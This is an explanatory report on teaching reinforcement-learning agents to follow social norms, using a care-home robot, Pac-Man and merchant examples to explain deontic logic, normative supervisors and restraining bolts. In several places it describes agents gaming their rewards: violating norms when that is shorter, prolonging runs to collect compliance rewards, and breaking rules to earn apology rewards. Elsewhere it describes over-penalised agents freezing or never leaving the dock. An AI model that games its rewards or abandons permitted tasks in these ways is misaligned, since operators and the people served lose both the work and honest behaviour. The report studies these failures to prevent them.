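# Aligning reinforcement-learning agents with social norms in spaces shared with people

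## Norms, environmental requirements and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that the designers assign to events. The method has no built-in concept of manners, law or safety, so designers who want such a program to share a building or a street with people have to add the norms of that place. Researchers disagree about where to get these norms and how strictly the program should follow them.

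A hypothetical delivery robot in a care home carries meal trays from the kitchen to residents' rooms, and its designers score it on deliveries. The shortest route crosses the common room, where residents watch television in the afternoon and nobody walks between the armchairs and the screen. A longer route follows a side corridor past a fire door that has to stay clear. Staff and residents share a pantry next to the kitchen. The robot is an agent in the technical sense because it observes a situation, chooses an action and so affects what happens next.

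### How the robot learns

Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, sets out the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process. A state is the situation as the agent perceives it. For the robot, that might mean its position, whether it holds a tray and where people are standing, or just the pixels from its camera. Each state has a set of available actions, such as moving in one of four directions or waiting. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to another. For example, when the robot heads for the common-room doorway, it gets there four times in five; otherwise, a resident is coming out and the robot stays where it is. A reward function assigns a number to each step. In this example, a step that does not finish the delivery scores −1, and the step that sets down the tray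 scores +10. These numbers are the task reward, which scores the assigned job without taking norms into account.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A robot can therefore respond later to who left the pantry open only if the state includes that fact.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training aims at the policy that collects the most reward over a whole run, with early rewards counting for more than late ones. How much more depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. For a run with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ the discounted return is

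$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t .$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot reaches a resident in three steps by way of the common room. Its rewards are −1, −1 and +10, so

$$G = -1 + 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.81 \times 10 = 6.2 .$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.5 the same trip would be worth only 1.0, because the delivery lies two steps off and each step halves it.

The Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the return, averaged over chance outcomes, that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. With probability 0.8, the robot gets through the doorway at once and earns 6.2. Otherwise, it loses a step while the resident passes and then finds the way clear, for a return of $-1 + 0.9 \times 6.2 = 4.58$. The Q-value of heading for the doorway is therefore $0.8 \times 6.2 + 0.2 \times 4.58$, or about 5.88.

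The robot does not know these figures at the start. In Q-learning, the algorithm Alcaraz uses, it tries actions, often at random in the beginning, and corrects its estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right).$$

Here $s'$ is the state in which the robot ends up, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the current estimate for heading to the doorway is 4. The robot gets through, receives a reward of −1, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 8. This trip implies a value of $-1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 6.2$, so with $\alpha$ at 0.5 the estimate rises from 4 to 5.1. After enough trips the estimates settle, and the final policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. When there are too many states to list, as with camera images, a neural network estimates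 the values, which is called deep reinforcement learning.

### Norms, and what they are not

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. Social pressure typically keeps them in place, ranging from a correction or a disapproving look to ostracism and violence. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) bases its account on convention and sanction. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A sanction encourages or discourages a change in behaviour. If the residents of the care home always take the same armchairs, that is a convention, and if they glare at a visitor who sits in the wrong one, it has become a norm. Conventions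 also differ in scope, from a pair of friends to a global culture, so the robot may be subject to the conventions of the night shift, the home and the country at once.

Norms can oblige (give way to residents on foot), prohibit (do not cross in front of the screen while someone is watching) or permit (use either lift). Any obligation can be rewritten as a prohibition, and vice versa. For example, an obligation to keep the fire door clear is a prohibition on leaving it blocked. In deontic logic, the logic of such concepts, this is written $\mathbf{O}p \leftrightarrow \mathbf{F}\neg p$. Permitting an action means not forbidding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists five traditional statuses, adding what one may omit and what is optional, meaning that one may do it or not. Most of what the robot does in a day is optional in this sense.

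Permissions matter most when they make an exception to a prohibition. Staff may allow the robot to cross in front of the television when it is carrying emergency medicine. Alcaraz would say that a robot that then crosses has neither complied with the norm nor violated it, because a norm is violated only when no exception applies at that moment. He notes that this differs from the more standard usage, in which any non-compliance is a violation. The distinction is useful because counting every crossing as a violation would make the robot look worse than it is.

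The classification of norms is disputed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Alcaraz's examples are legal norms (traffic law), social norms (queuing) and ethical norms (fairness in automated decisions). For a robot among people, it helps to distinguish norms by who upholds them. An authority enacts legal norms and can formally enforce them. Privacy law, for example, may restrict what the robot's camera records in a bedroom. Social norms are usually unwritten, and ordinary people maintain them by expecting one another to follow them. Safety norms are defined by their purpose, which is to prevent physical harm, so they can be legal or social. A rule limiting the robot to walking pace near residents is a safety norm whether it is found in a regulation, in the home's own handbook or only in the habits of the staff.

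A norm also differs from the value it serves. The norm about the television serves the residents' comfort, but other norms could serve it too, such as one that keeps robots out of the common room until dinner. Values come in degrees and can give way to one another, whereas a norm sorts behaviour into permitted and not permitted. Alcaraz's earlier system, AJAR, makes graded judgements. For each moral value, a software "judge" collects the arguments for and against the agent's last decision, discards those that other arguments defeat, and can return the share of the remaining arguments that support the decision, a number between 0 and 1. Alcaraz thinks such scores are acceptable where ethics calls for compromise but wrong for norms, because complying with a norm is an obligation rather than a negotiable preference.

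People who disagree about values can still share norms. The ICML talk abstract *Alignment is social* treats this as central to human alignment. It describes societies as bringing behaviour into line with shared classifications of what is acceptable, without needing everyone to have the same preferences. The residents may care about different things, such as quiet, politeness or the plot of the programme, but they all object when someone blocks the screen.

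An environmental requirement is a condition that the setting itself imposes. For example, a lift has a weight limit, a wet floor calls for a lower speed, and milk has to go back in the fridge. These requirements hold even if nobody minds when they are broken, since milk left out sours regardless. Norms often grow up around such requirements, so the robot has to meet both. Many requirements concern the condition in which shared things are left, and the usual reinforcement-learning set-up can miss violations of these. If a training episode ends when the tray reaches the table, there is no later step at which the robot can be penalised for what it left open or spilled on the way.

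### Why the robot crosses in front of the television

The set of actions in a Markov decision process lists what the agent can do. A wall removes an action from that set, but a norm against driving between the armchairs and the screen leaves the robot able to move there as easily as anywhere else, with transition probabilities similar to those of any other stretch of floor. Only some of the possible actions are permitted, and the task reward does not distinguish them from the rest.

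Compare the two routes. The trip through the common room takes three steps and is worth 6.2 if the doorway is clear, or 5.88 on average. Let the side corridor take five steps. Its return is

$$-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - 0.729 + 0.6561 \times 10 \approx 3.12 .$$

A robot that has learned these values correctly goes through the common room every time, because the values do not account for the residents' annoyance. A better learning algorithm would only make the robot cross the room more reliably.

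In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) illustrate the same gap with a post-office robot that earns reward for each form it stamps and nothing for helping a customer. They built small text-based worlds to study it. In one, the agent plays a superhero who must stop a bank robbery, either by beating up an informant and shooting the robber, or by doing the informant a favour and talking the robber into surrendering. They made the violent path shorter, expecting that an agent with only the task reward would learn it. By contrast, in a world set in a sports team's changing room, the agent can interrupt a teammate but earns nothing for it, so an ordinary reward-trained agent should learn not to interrupt.

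The second world shows that reward-trained agents are indifferent to norm violations and do not seek them out. How often they violate a norm depends on whether it stands in the way of the reward. If the side corridor were the shorter route, the care-home robot would always respect the television norm, but would start violating the norm if someone moved a cupboard and made the other route shorter.

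The effect is large when the norm rules out the easiest way to do the task. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests unfamiliar norms in settings where the shortest route always breaks the norm. A deep reinforcement-learning agent trained without penalties for violations or collisions completed every task on the layout it knew, but did so without a violation in only 6.7% of episodes. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) reports a related result from a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. It compares a reinforcement-learning agent trained on the task reward alone with one that also earned reward for being predictable, for matching its values to the other party's and for taking account of who held the advantage. Only the second agent coordinated about as well as language-model agents that had the same principles in their prompts.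 This comparison concerns coordination more than prohibitions, but in both studies learning to do the task well did not by itself produce considerate behaviour.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that designers cannot write a complete reward. Economists have long held that a contract between a principal and an agent leaves most future situations unaddressed, and a reward function is incomplete in the same way. Hadfield and colleagues add that an agent optimising an incomplete objective may take resources away from the things the objective omits, rather than just ignore them, to serve the things it measures, as the robot does with the residents' view of the screen.

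### Three standards of alignment with norms

The literature contains at least three standards for success, and a robot can meet one while failing another.

The strictest standard is zero violations. It is easy to state and check, and several recent tests combine it with the task in a measure called joint success, which requires the agent to finish the job without breaking a norm. Without the task requirement, zero violations would be a poor standard, because a robot that never leaves its charging dock breaks no prohibition. Its main weakness appears when every option breaks a norm. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) recall an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stands motionless because moving either way would bring it closer to breaking one of its laws, which puts its human colleagues in great danger. They also cite experiments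 in which "ethical" robots ran into similar deadlocks. If a resident has fallen asleep with their legs across the side corridor, and the robot can only wake them or back up against the fire door, a zero-violation standard marks both options as failures and gives no reason to choose between them.

A more forgiving standard asks for as few violations as the situation allows. Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives it a precise form, with terms taken from earlier work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. Alongside the task reward the agent receives a second reward that registers non-compliance. Write $V_{\mathcal N}^{\pi}$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect on this compliance score, and $V_x^{\pi}$ for its return on the task. A policy is "ethical" if no other policy does better on compliance, and "ethical-optimal" if it also does best on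 the task among the ethical ones:

$$\Pi_{\text{eth}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V_{\mathcal N}^{\pi}, \qquad \pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{eth}}} V_x^{\pi} .$$

When every option in the corridor violates a norm, an ethical-optimal robot still acts, choosing the option with the least violation. Simply counting violations treats waking a resident and blocking a fire exit as equally bad, and anyone who weights them differently has to defend the weights. If the designers discount violations as they discount rewards, then with $\gamma$ at 0.9 a violation ten steps away counts for about a third of one committed now, so postponing it looks like an improvement. If each trip carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of obstructing someone and staying at the dock carries none, the only ethical policies are the ones that keep the robot at the dock, unless delivering the meals is itself an obligation. Designers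 can instead tolerate a set level of expected violations, though Alcaraz objects that the choice of level is arbitrary.

Both of these standards assume that somebody has a list of the norms. Under an imitation standard, which needs no list, an agent passes if an observer cannot tell its behaviour from that of local people. This standard derives from the "moral Turing test" for machines that make moral judgements, which in turn derives from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Hadfield and her co-authors come close to this standard when they call for agents whose beliefs and choices mirror those of the people around them, but they want agents to mirror people's ability to predict what a community will disapprove of, which goes deeper than surface resemblance.

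Local people break their own norms, so a robot that imitated the staff exactly would also copy the nurse who props the fire door open to smoke. People and robots do not always have the same obligations either. A nurse may enter a bedroom without knocking in circumstances where a robot with a camera should not. Finally, an agent can fail an indistinguishability test by doing better than the people it is compared with. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants correctly distinguished a language model's moral explanations from human ones, although they had rated the model's as better in quality. That experiment used written passages, so it provides little evidence about how a robot moves through a room.

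In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) propose replacing imitation with verification, which means building the system so that its decisions explicitly refer to norms, and checking those decisions. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) keeps Turing's test but interprets it as a call for "fair play" rather than perfect imitation. People already judge one another's intelligence through conversation, so fairness means holding machines to the same standard. In the care home, this would mean expecting of the robot what residents expect of a new member of staff, which is more sensible than requiring it to pass for one. This approach still requires some account of what the residents expect.

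### Following norms and doing right

All of these standards measure an agent against the norms a group actually has, not whether those norms are good. Al Nahian and colleagues state that their "normative alignment" is descriptive ethics, meaning that it records what a given set of people approve of without claiming that they are right. Tennant and colleagues likewise leave open which values an agent should have and who should decide. If staff in a care home habitually talk over residents with dementia, that is a norm of sorts, and a robot that learned it would be well aligned with the staff but would treat the residents badly. Norms can be unjust, and communities can criticise and change their own.

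The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on Adam Smith, whose moral person consults an imagined impartial spectator and tries to avoid deserving blame, not just receiving it. A robot that learns only from disapproval learns to avoid receiving blame. If the residents are too frail or too polite to complain, it learns that anything it does is acceptable. Knowing the norms is not enough either. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* observes that its language model could tell moral transgressions from merely conventional ones, and that criminal psychopaths can too.

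Proposals for giving an agent norms fall into three families, which Tennant and colleagues arrange along a continuum. In top-down methods, designers write the norms as explicit rules. People can inspect these rules, but they seldom cover every situation and may contradict one another. In bottom-up methods, the agent learns norms from human behaviour, text, feedback or penalties. It adapts better to unforeseen cases, but there is no guarantee about exactly what it has learned. Hybrid methods give a learning agent some explicit principles. For example, a rule-based supervisor can report violations to a robot that is still learning to navigate a building by trial and error.

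## Writing norms as rules that behaviour can be checked against

Suppose the care home requires everyone who works there to knock before entering an occupied room. A new carer needs no further explanation, but for the robot, designers have to turn the rule into a test that software can run at every step, vetoing or penalising actions that break it. The translation has four steps: labels, definitions, obligations and timing. Much of the research on it comes from TU Wien, the Vienna University of Technology, where Emery Neufeld and colleagues have worked on it since 2021.

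### From sensor readings to social facts

The robot's state may consist only of camera pixels, whereas norms refer to things like doors and people. Designers therefore add a labelling function, which attaches to each state the simple statements that are true in it, such as "door ahead" or "person inside". Each label is either true or false. Actions need labels too, since many norms concern what an agent does as well as where it ends up.

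None of these labels covers knocking, or entering a room in the sense the staff mean. Constitutive norms connect the labels to the staff's terms. They have the form "in context C, X counts as Y"; for example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, borrows the philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute facts, which hold whatever institutions people have, and institutional facts, which make sense only within them. If a rule forbids violating patient privacy, the fact that someone opened a particular file conflicts with the rule only once a constitutive norm adds that opening that file counts as violating patient privacy. For the robot, driving over the threshold while a person is inside counts as entering an occupied room ("enter" for short), and tapping on the door counts as knocking.

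### Obligations that can give way

The third step is to state what the robot must or must not do. In deontic logic the rule becomes $\mathbf{F}(\text{enter} \mid \neg\text{knocked})$, which means that the robot is forbidden to enter if it has not knocked. Taken literally, this forbids entering without knocking even when a resident is lying on the floor with a broken hip.

Neufeld's group uses defeasible deontic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Its strict rules have no exceptions. Its defeasible rules hold unless something blocks them, and a "defeater" can block a defeasible rule without establishing any duty of its own. The knocking norm and its exception look like this:

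$$r_1: \neg\text{knocked} \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{enter}, \qquad r_2: \text{emergency} \rightsquigarrow_O \text{enter} .$$

The subscript $O$ marks rules about obligation. In an emergency $r_2$ blocks $r_1$, so the robot may go in but does not have to. To require the robot to go in, its designers make $r_2$ a defeasible rule as well and rank it above $r_1$. The theorem prover SPINdle then uses the current facts and the rules to compute which obligations hold, in time that grows linearly with the size of the rule set.

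Neufeld defines a violation as a case where the prover can derive that $l$ is obligatory but cannot derive that $l$ is true. This definition handles duties that an agent can fulfil in several ways, which the group's earlier method of looking for forbidden actions did not. Suppose the robot must announce itself, and can do so by tapping or by playing a chime. Under the earlier method, making either action obligatory ruled out the other, because the robot can do only one thing at a time. Under the newer definition, either action makes "announced" true and so fulfils the duty.

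### Remembering the knock

A camera image of the door doesn't show whether the robot has already knocked, so the fourth step needs a logic of time. The usual choice is linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), where a trace is the list of labels that were true at each step of a run. The formula $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ is true at some step, and $p \,\mathcal{U}\, q$ means that $p$ stays true until $q$ becomes true.

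*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes each norm by the condition under which an agent violates it. It distinguishes three kinds of obligation, each triggered by an event $\beta$. The care-home examples are this report's own.

| Obligation | Example | Violated when |
|---|---|---|
| Do $\alpha$ whenever $\beta$ holds | Keep to walking pace near residents | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha)$ |
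| Maintain $\alpha$ until $\delta$ | Stay outside until you have knocked | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\delta \,\mathcal{U}\, \neg\alpha))$ |
| Achieve $\alpha$ before $\delta$ | Put the milk back before the kitchen closes | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\alpha \,\mathcal{U}\, \delta))$ |

For the knocking norm, arriving at the door is the trigger and the knock ends the obligation to stay outside:

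$$\psi = \Diamond(\text{arrive} \wedge (\neg\text{knock} \,\mathcal{U}\, \text{enter})) .$$

A standard procedure converts any such formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels one step at a time and tracks progress by moving between states. The automaton for $\psi$ has three states, which is the number it needs. It starts in "clear" and moves to "pending" when the robot arrives at a door. A knock returns it to "clear". If the robot enters while the state is "pending", the automaton moves to "violated", which triggers the penalty.

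The robot must be able to observe the automaton's state as well as the door. A robot that observes only the door can learn only one action for it. It will either enter every resident's room without knocking or knock repeatedly without ever entering, because the door looks the same after each knock. When the observation includes the automaton's state, "door, pending" and "door, clear" are different situations, and the robot can learn to knock in the first and enter in the second. The Markov assumption then holds again, and ordinary Q-learning works. However, every norm multiplies the number of states. Ten norms with three automaton states each would multiply it by $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

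### Duties that begin with a breach

If the robot has entered without knocking, the staff would want it to stop, apologise and back out. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises only when someone has broken another duty. In a well-known example from the philosopher James Forrester, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently.

A plain list of forbidden actions cannot express duties that arise only after a norm is broken. It can forbid entering without knocking, but it can't require an apology afterwards. Combining both norms in a single temporal formula doesn't work either. The formula "never enter without knocking, and apologise if you do" becomes false as soon as the robot enters without knocking, and no apology can make it true again, so the robot gains nothing by apologising. Rewarding every compliant act is worse, because a robot that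 earns points for each apology can collect them by entering without knocking and then apologising.

Penalties can also fail to produce the intended behaviour if they are all the same. Neufeld shows this with a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them to market through areas with bandits. A "pacifist" merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in one, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. The method from *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, which gives the agent a fixed penalty for any non-compliant action, produced a merchant that avoided danger where possible and otherwise fought. Being in the dangerous area was already a violation, so fighting and negotiating carried the same penalty, and fighting let the merchant keep its goods.

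Neufeld's remedy is to count violations. When actions are otherwise equally compliant over the long run, the agent takes the one with the fewest violations. Fighting breaks two norms and negotiating breaks one, so the merchant handed over its goods as required instead of fighting. On another map, it entered a dangerous area because the detour would have taken it through two others.

### The normative supervisor

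Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced the normative supervisor in 2021 and tested it at length in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022). This action filter sits between the agent's perception and its policy. At each step it turns the current situation into facts, adds the norms as rules and uses SPINdle to work out which actions are forbidden. The agent then picks the action it values most from those that remain. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each one by how many rules it follows and how many it defeats, and offers the least bad. It also records the circumstances of each violation.

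The test was the arcade game Pac-Man. The agent earns 10 points for each food pellet it eats and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point per move. Two ghosts wander the maze and can kill the agent, but after it eats a "power pellet" they become scared for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. The agent can only stop or move in one of four directions, so constitutive norms have to specify when a move counts as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts if a scared ghost is close enough to be in the same cell after the move.

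Over 1,000 games, an agent trained on the score alone won 90.9% and ate about 1.74 ghosts per game. With the supervisor switched on, the same agent won 90.7% and ate 0.043 ghosts per game. Its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210, roughly the number of points it had earned from eating ghosts. The prover took about a millisecond per decision. Neufeld and colleagues also proved that the agent always has a compliant move except when scared ghosts close in from both sides or one traps it in a dead end.

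These positions show the limits of a filter that acts only at the last moment. The agent had learned to play without the norm, so it did not try to avoid them. The researchers tried to prevent the dilemma by also forbidding the agent to eat power pellets. It then ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games, partly because the supervisor kept blocking the move it preferred and its second choice was often to stand still.

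The supervisor did handle a contrary-to-duty obligation. The researchers added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still, and applied it to a recorded position with no compliant move. The supervisor now recommended only stopping, because moving east or west would break both the new rule and the ban on eating ghosts.

The same prover can also issue penalties during training, so that the agent learns to plan around the norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* compared the two uses on a tiny maze with one ghost, training for 9,000 games and testing on 1,000:

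| Penalties in training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Supervision alone stopped the violations but made the agent play very badly. With training alone, the agent still ate one ghost in every seven games. Combining the two won the most games and almost eliminated violations. Neufeld's analogy is a self-driving car that detects that a private road is off limits only when it gets there. If the street leading to it is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. It could have taken another route had the rule been available earlier.

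Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow. Neufeld later replaced the prover with a precomputed table of the number of violations for every combination of relevant labels and actions, which cut training time by about 99.5%. The table doubles in size with each additional label, so twenty labels mean about a million combinations per action. The supervisor also cannot represent deadlines.

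In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) present two algorithms. One checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations, and the other modifies its policy so that it meets obligations written in their logic. They argue that working with logic instead of rewards makes the trade-offs easier to see.

### Restraining bolts

Temporal logic handles the deadlines that the supervisor cannot. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a mechanism named after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. A restraining bolt is a set of temporal formulas, each paired with a reward that the agent receives when its behaviour satisfies the formula. Automata track the formulas, and the agent observes the automata's states.

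The agent needs to see how far each formula has progressed, but it does not need to perceive the things the formulas are about. In one example, a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party perceives only where the items and guests are. The bolt requires it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. To check this, the bolt tracks each guest's identity, age and what they have received, none of which the robot perceives. An authority could therefore attach a bolt to a robot that someone else designed, as long as the authority knows roughly how large the robot's own rewards are.

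Rewards suit a goal such as serving every guest, but they work poorly for norms. An agent complies with "do not enter without knocking" whenever it is nowhere near a door. If the restraining bolt rewards compliance, it does so at every one of those steps, and the agent can collect more reward by prolonging the run. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles for this reason in their experiments.

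They work through a small case with the merchant. It stands in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree between it and the market. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers, and a norm forbids taking wood. The bolt pays $r$ for every step without a violation, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The merchant can obey and sell only ore, disobey and sell both, or stay among the bandits and make fifteen futile attempts to escape, at the end of which it loses 50 points. Obeying beats disobeying only if

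$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^{6} \approx 103.1 ,$$

and it beats loitering only if

$$r < \frac{50\gamma^{2} + 100\gamma^{10} + 50\gamma^{15}}{\gamma^{10} + \gamma^{11} + \gamma^{12} + \gamma^{13} + \gamma^{14}} \approx 60.0 .$$

No value of $r$ satisfies both conditions. The obedient trip takes ten steps and loitering takes fifteen, so a reward large enough to protect the tree also makes it worthwhile for the agent to loiter and be robbed.

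The normative restraining bolt reverses the scheme by giving a penalty of $r$ for each violation and no reward for compliance. In the merchant's case the penalty must still exceed 103.1, but there is no upper limit, because loitering no longer earns a reward. Giving a reward of $r$ for every step without a violation is equivalent to giving a penalty of $r$ for each violation and adding a reward of $r$ for every step of the run. The added reward does no harm if all runs have the same length, but an agent that can prolong its run will do so to collect more of it. The idea of defining a norm by the sanction for breaking it comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 proposed reducing obligation to the claim that failing to do something necessarily leads to a sanction.

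Each norm has its own formula and its own penalty, which makes contrary-to-duty obligations straightforward. The pacifist merchant lost 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked. When it had to cross one such area, it gave up its goods, and it avoided the next one. The automaton must reset after a violation. Otherwise the merchant would have kept being penalised after its first violation whatever it did, and would have had no reason to avoid a second. An exception is handled by a reward that cancels the penalty. The merchant lost 100 for taking wood but regained 100 if it had none yet, so it took wood exactly once. Given a norm to reach the market before sunset, it chose a shorter and less profitable route. The researchers found all these penalties by trial and error, though the group has since developed ways to calculate them from a ranking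 of the norms.

These were small worlds in which the agent could store every value in a table. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, combined normative restraining bolts with neural networks in a larger Pac-Man game. Agents without norms ate about 3.7 of a possible four ghosts per game. Agents trained with the new method under the vegan norm ate fewer than 0.01, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for two rival methods, although the new method used more training. In another version, one norm required the agent to eat a ghost early on, which made the vegan norm hard to obey. A contrary-to-duty norm required the agent to give up a turn after eating a ghost. Agents trained with one of the two learning algorithms always gave up the turn, while those trained with the other failed to do so about three times in a thousand games.

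### Where the translation fails

In all of these experiments the game supplied correct labels, but a robot has to infer from its sensors whether a bedroom is occupied. Suppose it visits 40 occupied rooms a day and its detector misses one sleeping resident in twenty. Knocking takes time, so the robot learns not to knock at rooms labelled empty, and it walks in on two people a day. The log records no violations, because the prover and the automaton check the labels and not the room. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels lead to missed and undeserved penalties, which slow learning and make the resulting policy worse.

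Even with correct labels, an agent cannot learn to treat two cases differently if it cannot perceive the difference between them. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Pac-Man was allowed to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The penalties reflected this, but the agent's description of the maze counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour, so it learned to leave both alone. After the researchers gave it separate features for the two colours, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

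Vague words are harder to fix than bad sensors. In the same paper, Pac-Man has a duty to be "benevolent", but the rules specify only that eating a person is not benevolent and that a blue ghost counts as a person. This definition is precise but leaves out nearly everything people mean by benevolence. The knocking norm has the same problem on a smaller scale. A robot satisfies $\psi$ if it taps on the door and drives in a second later, even though the purpose of knocking is to give the resident a chance to answer. The designers can add a waiting time, but then they need a label for "come in", another for "not now", and a rule for residents who cannot hear the knock.

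Somebody has to think of all this in advance and write it down. Even in Pac-Man, the researchers had to study violation reports to learn which situations to forbid, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that it may not always be possible to design feasible rules that avoid them. But a violation report identifies the norm that the robot broke, and the home can change a norm in the supervisor without retraining the robot, which it could not do if the robot had learned the norm from penalties. Neufeld argues against relying on human examples instead, because there may not be enough of them and nobody has proposed a way to verify that they show ethical behaviour.

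## Weighing compliance against the task reward

Even if the care home's sensors and labels caught every violation, the designers would still have to decide how much weight to give a violation relative to a quick delivery. At noon, the residents' queue at the dining-room hatch stretches across the robot's route. Cutting through it takes 6 steps and going round takes 10. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the reward for the delivery is the same either way.

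### A fixed penalty

The simplest method subtracts a fixed number, the penalty weight, from the robot's reward each time it breaks the norm. If the penalty is $p$, cutting through lowers the reward by $6 + p$ and going round lowers it by 10, so the robot cuts through whenever $p$ is below 4. A penalty of 5 keeps the robot out of this queue. On a longer route, where cutting through takes 8 steps and going round takes 20, the robot cuts through despite the same penalty, because it saves 12 steps. The penalty only sets an exchange rate between violations and steps, so whether the robot obeys depends on the layout of the building, even though the residents mind just as much in both cases.

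Discounting changes how large the penalty must be. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the four extra steps come at the end of the trip and together count for only $\gamma^6 + \gamma^7 + \gamma^8 + \gamma^9 \approx 1.83$. If the robot meets the queue on its third step, the penalty is multiplied by $\gamma^2 = 0.81$, so a penalty above 2.26 is enough. Discounting makes a penalty less effective when the violation comes late. Suppose putting the milk back takes one extra step now, but the violation registers only when the kitchen closes 20 steps later. A penalty of 5 then counts for $5 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.61$, which is less than the extra step, so the robot leaves the milk out.

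A penalty far larger than any possible saving works if the robot can be certain of avoiding violations. Suppose instead that a delivery earns 30, staying at the dock earns nothing, and on one trip in a hundred the robot ends up in the queue by accident because a resident steps back. Going round the queue earns $30 - 10 = 20$ before penalties. A penalty of 5,000 reduces the reward by an average of 50 per trip, so the robot earns more by never leaving the dock.

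Li and colleagues saw agents freeze in a similar way. Their deep reinforcement-learning agents earned 10 for each goal and lost 0.1 per step, with penalties of 20 per norm violation and 5 per collision. On the familiar layout, the two penalties together cut average task success from 100% to 10.7%, while joint success rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. The agents waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else. Waiting was only part of the problem, because adding a reward for moving towards the goal raised task success to 39.0% but joint success only to 8.7%. Neither of the two network designs they tried achieved any violation-free successes on norms about queueing. They trained each design only once per norm, so better-tuned agents might do better.

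Finding a workable penalty by trial and error also takes many training runs. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show this with neural networks that are not reinforcement-learning agents. In one experiment, a network had to lose at least half its connections, and it took seven full training runs to find a penalty that did this without removing far too many. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target.

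### A limit on expected violations

Constrained optimisation lets designers choose the level of violations instead of the price. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the task return that policy $\pi$ can expect, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected number of violations per trip, and $d$ for the limit:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d .$$

The most common way to solve this is the Lagrangian method. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, writes it as

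$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; -J_r(\pi) + \lambda \left(J_c(\pi) - d\right).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. After each round it becomes $\max(0, \lambda + \eta(J_c - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size. It rises while the robot exceeds the limit $d$ and falls while the robot stays under it.

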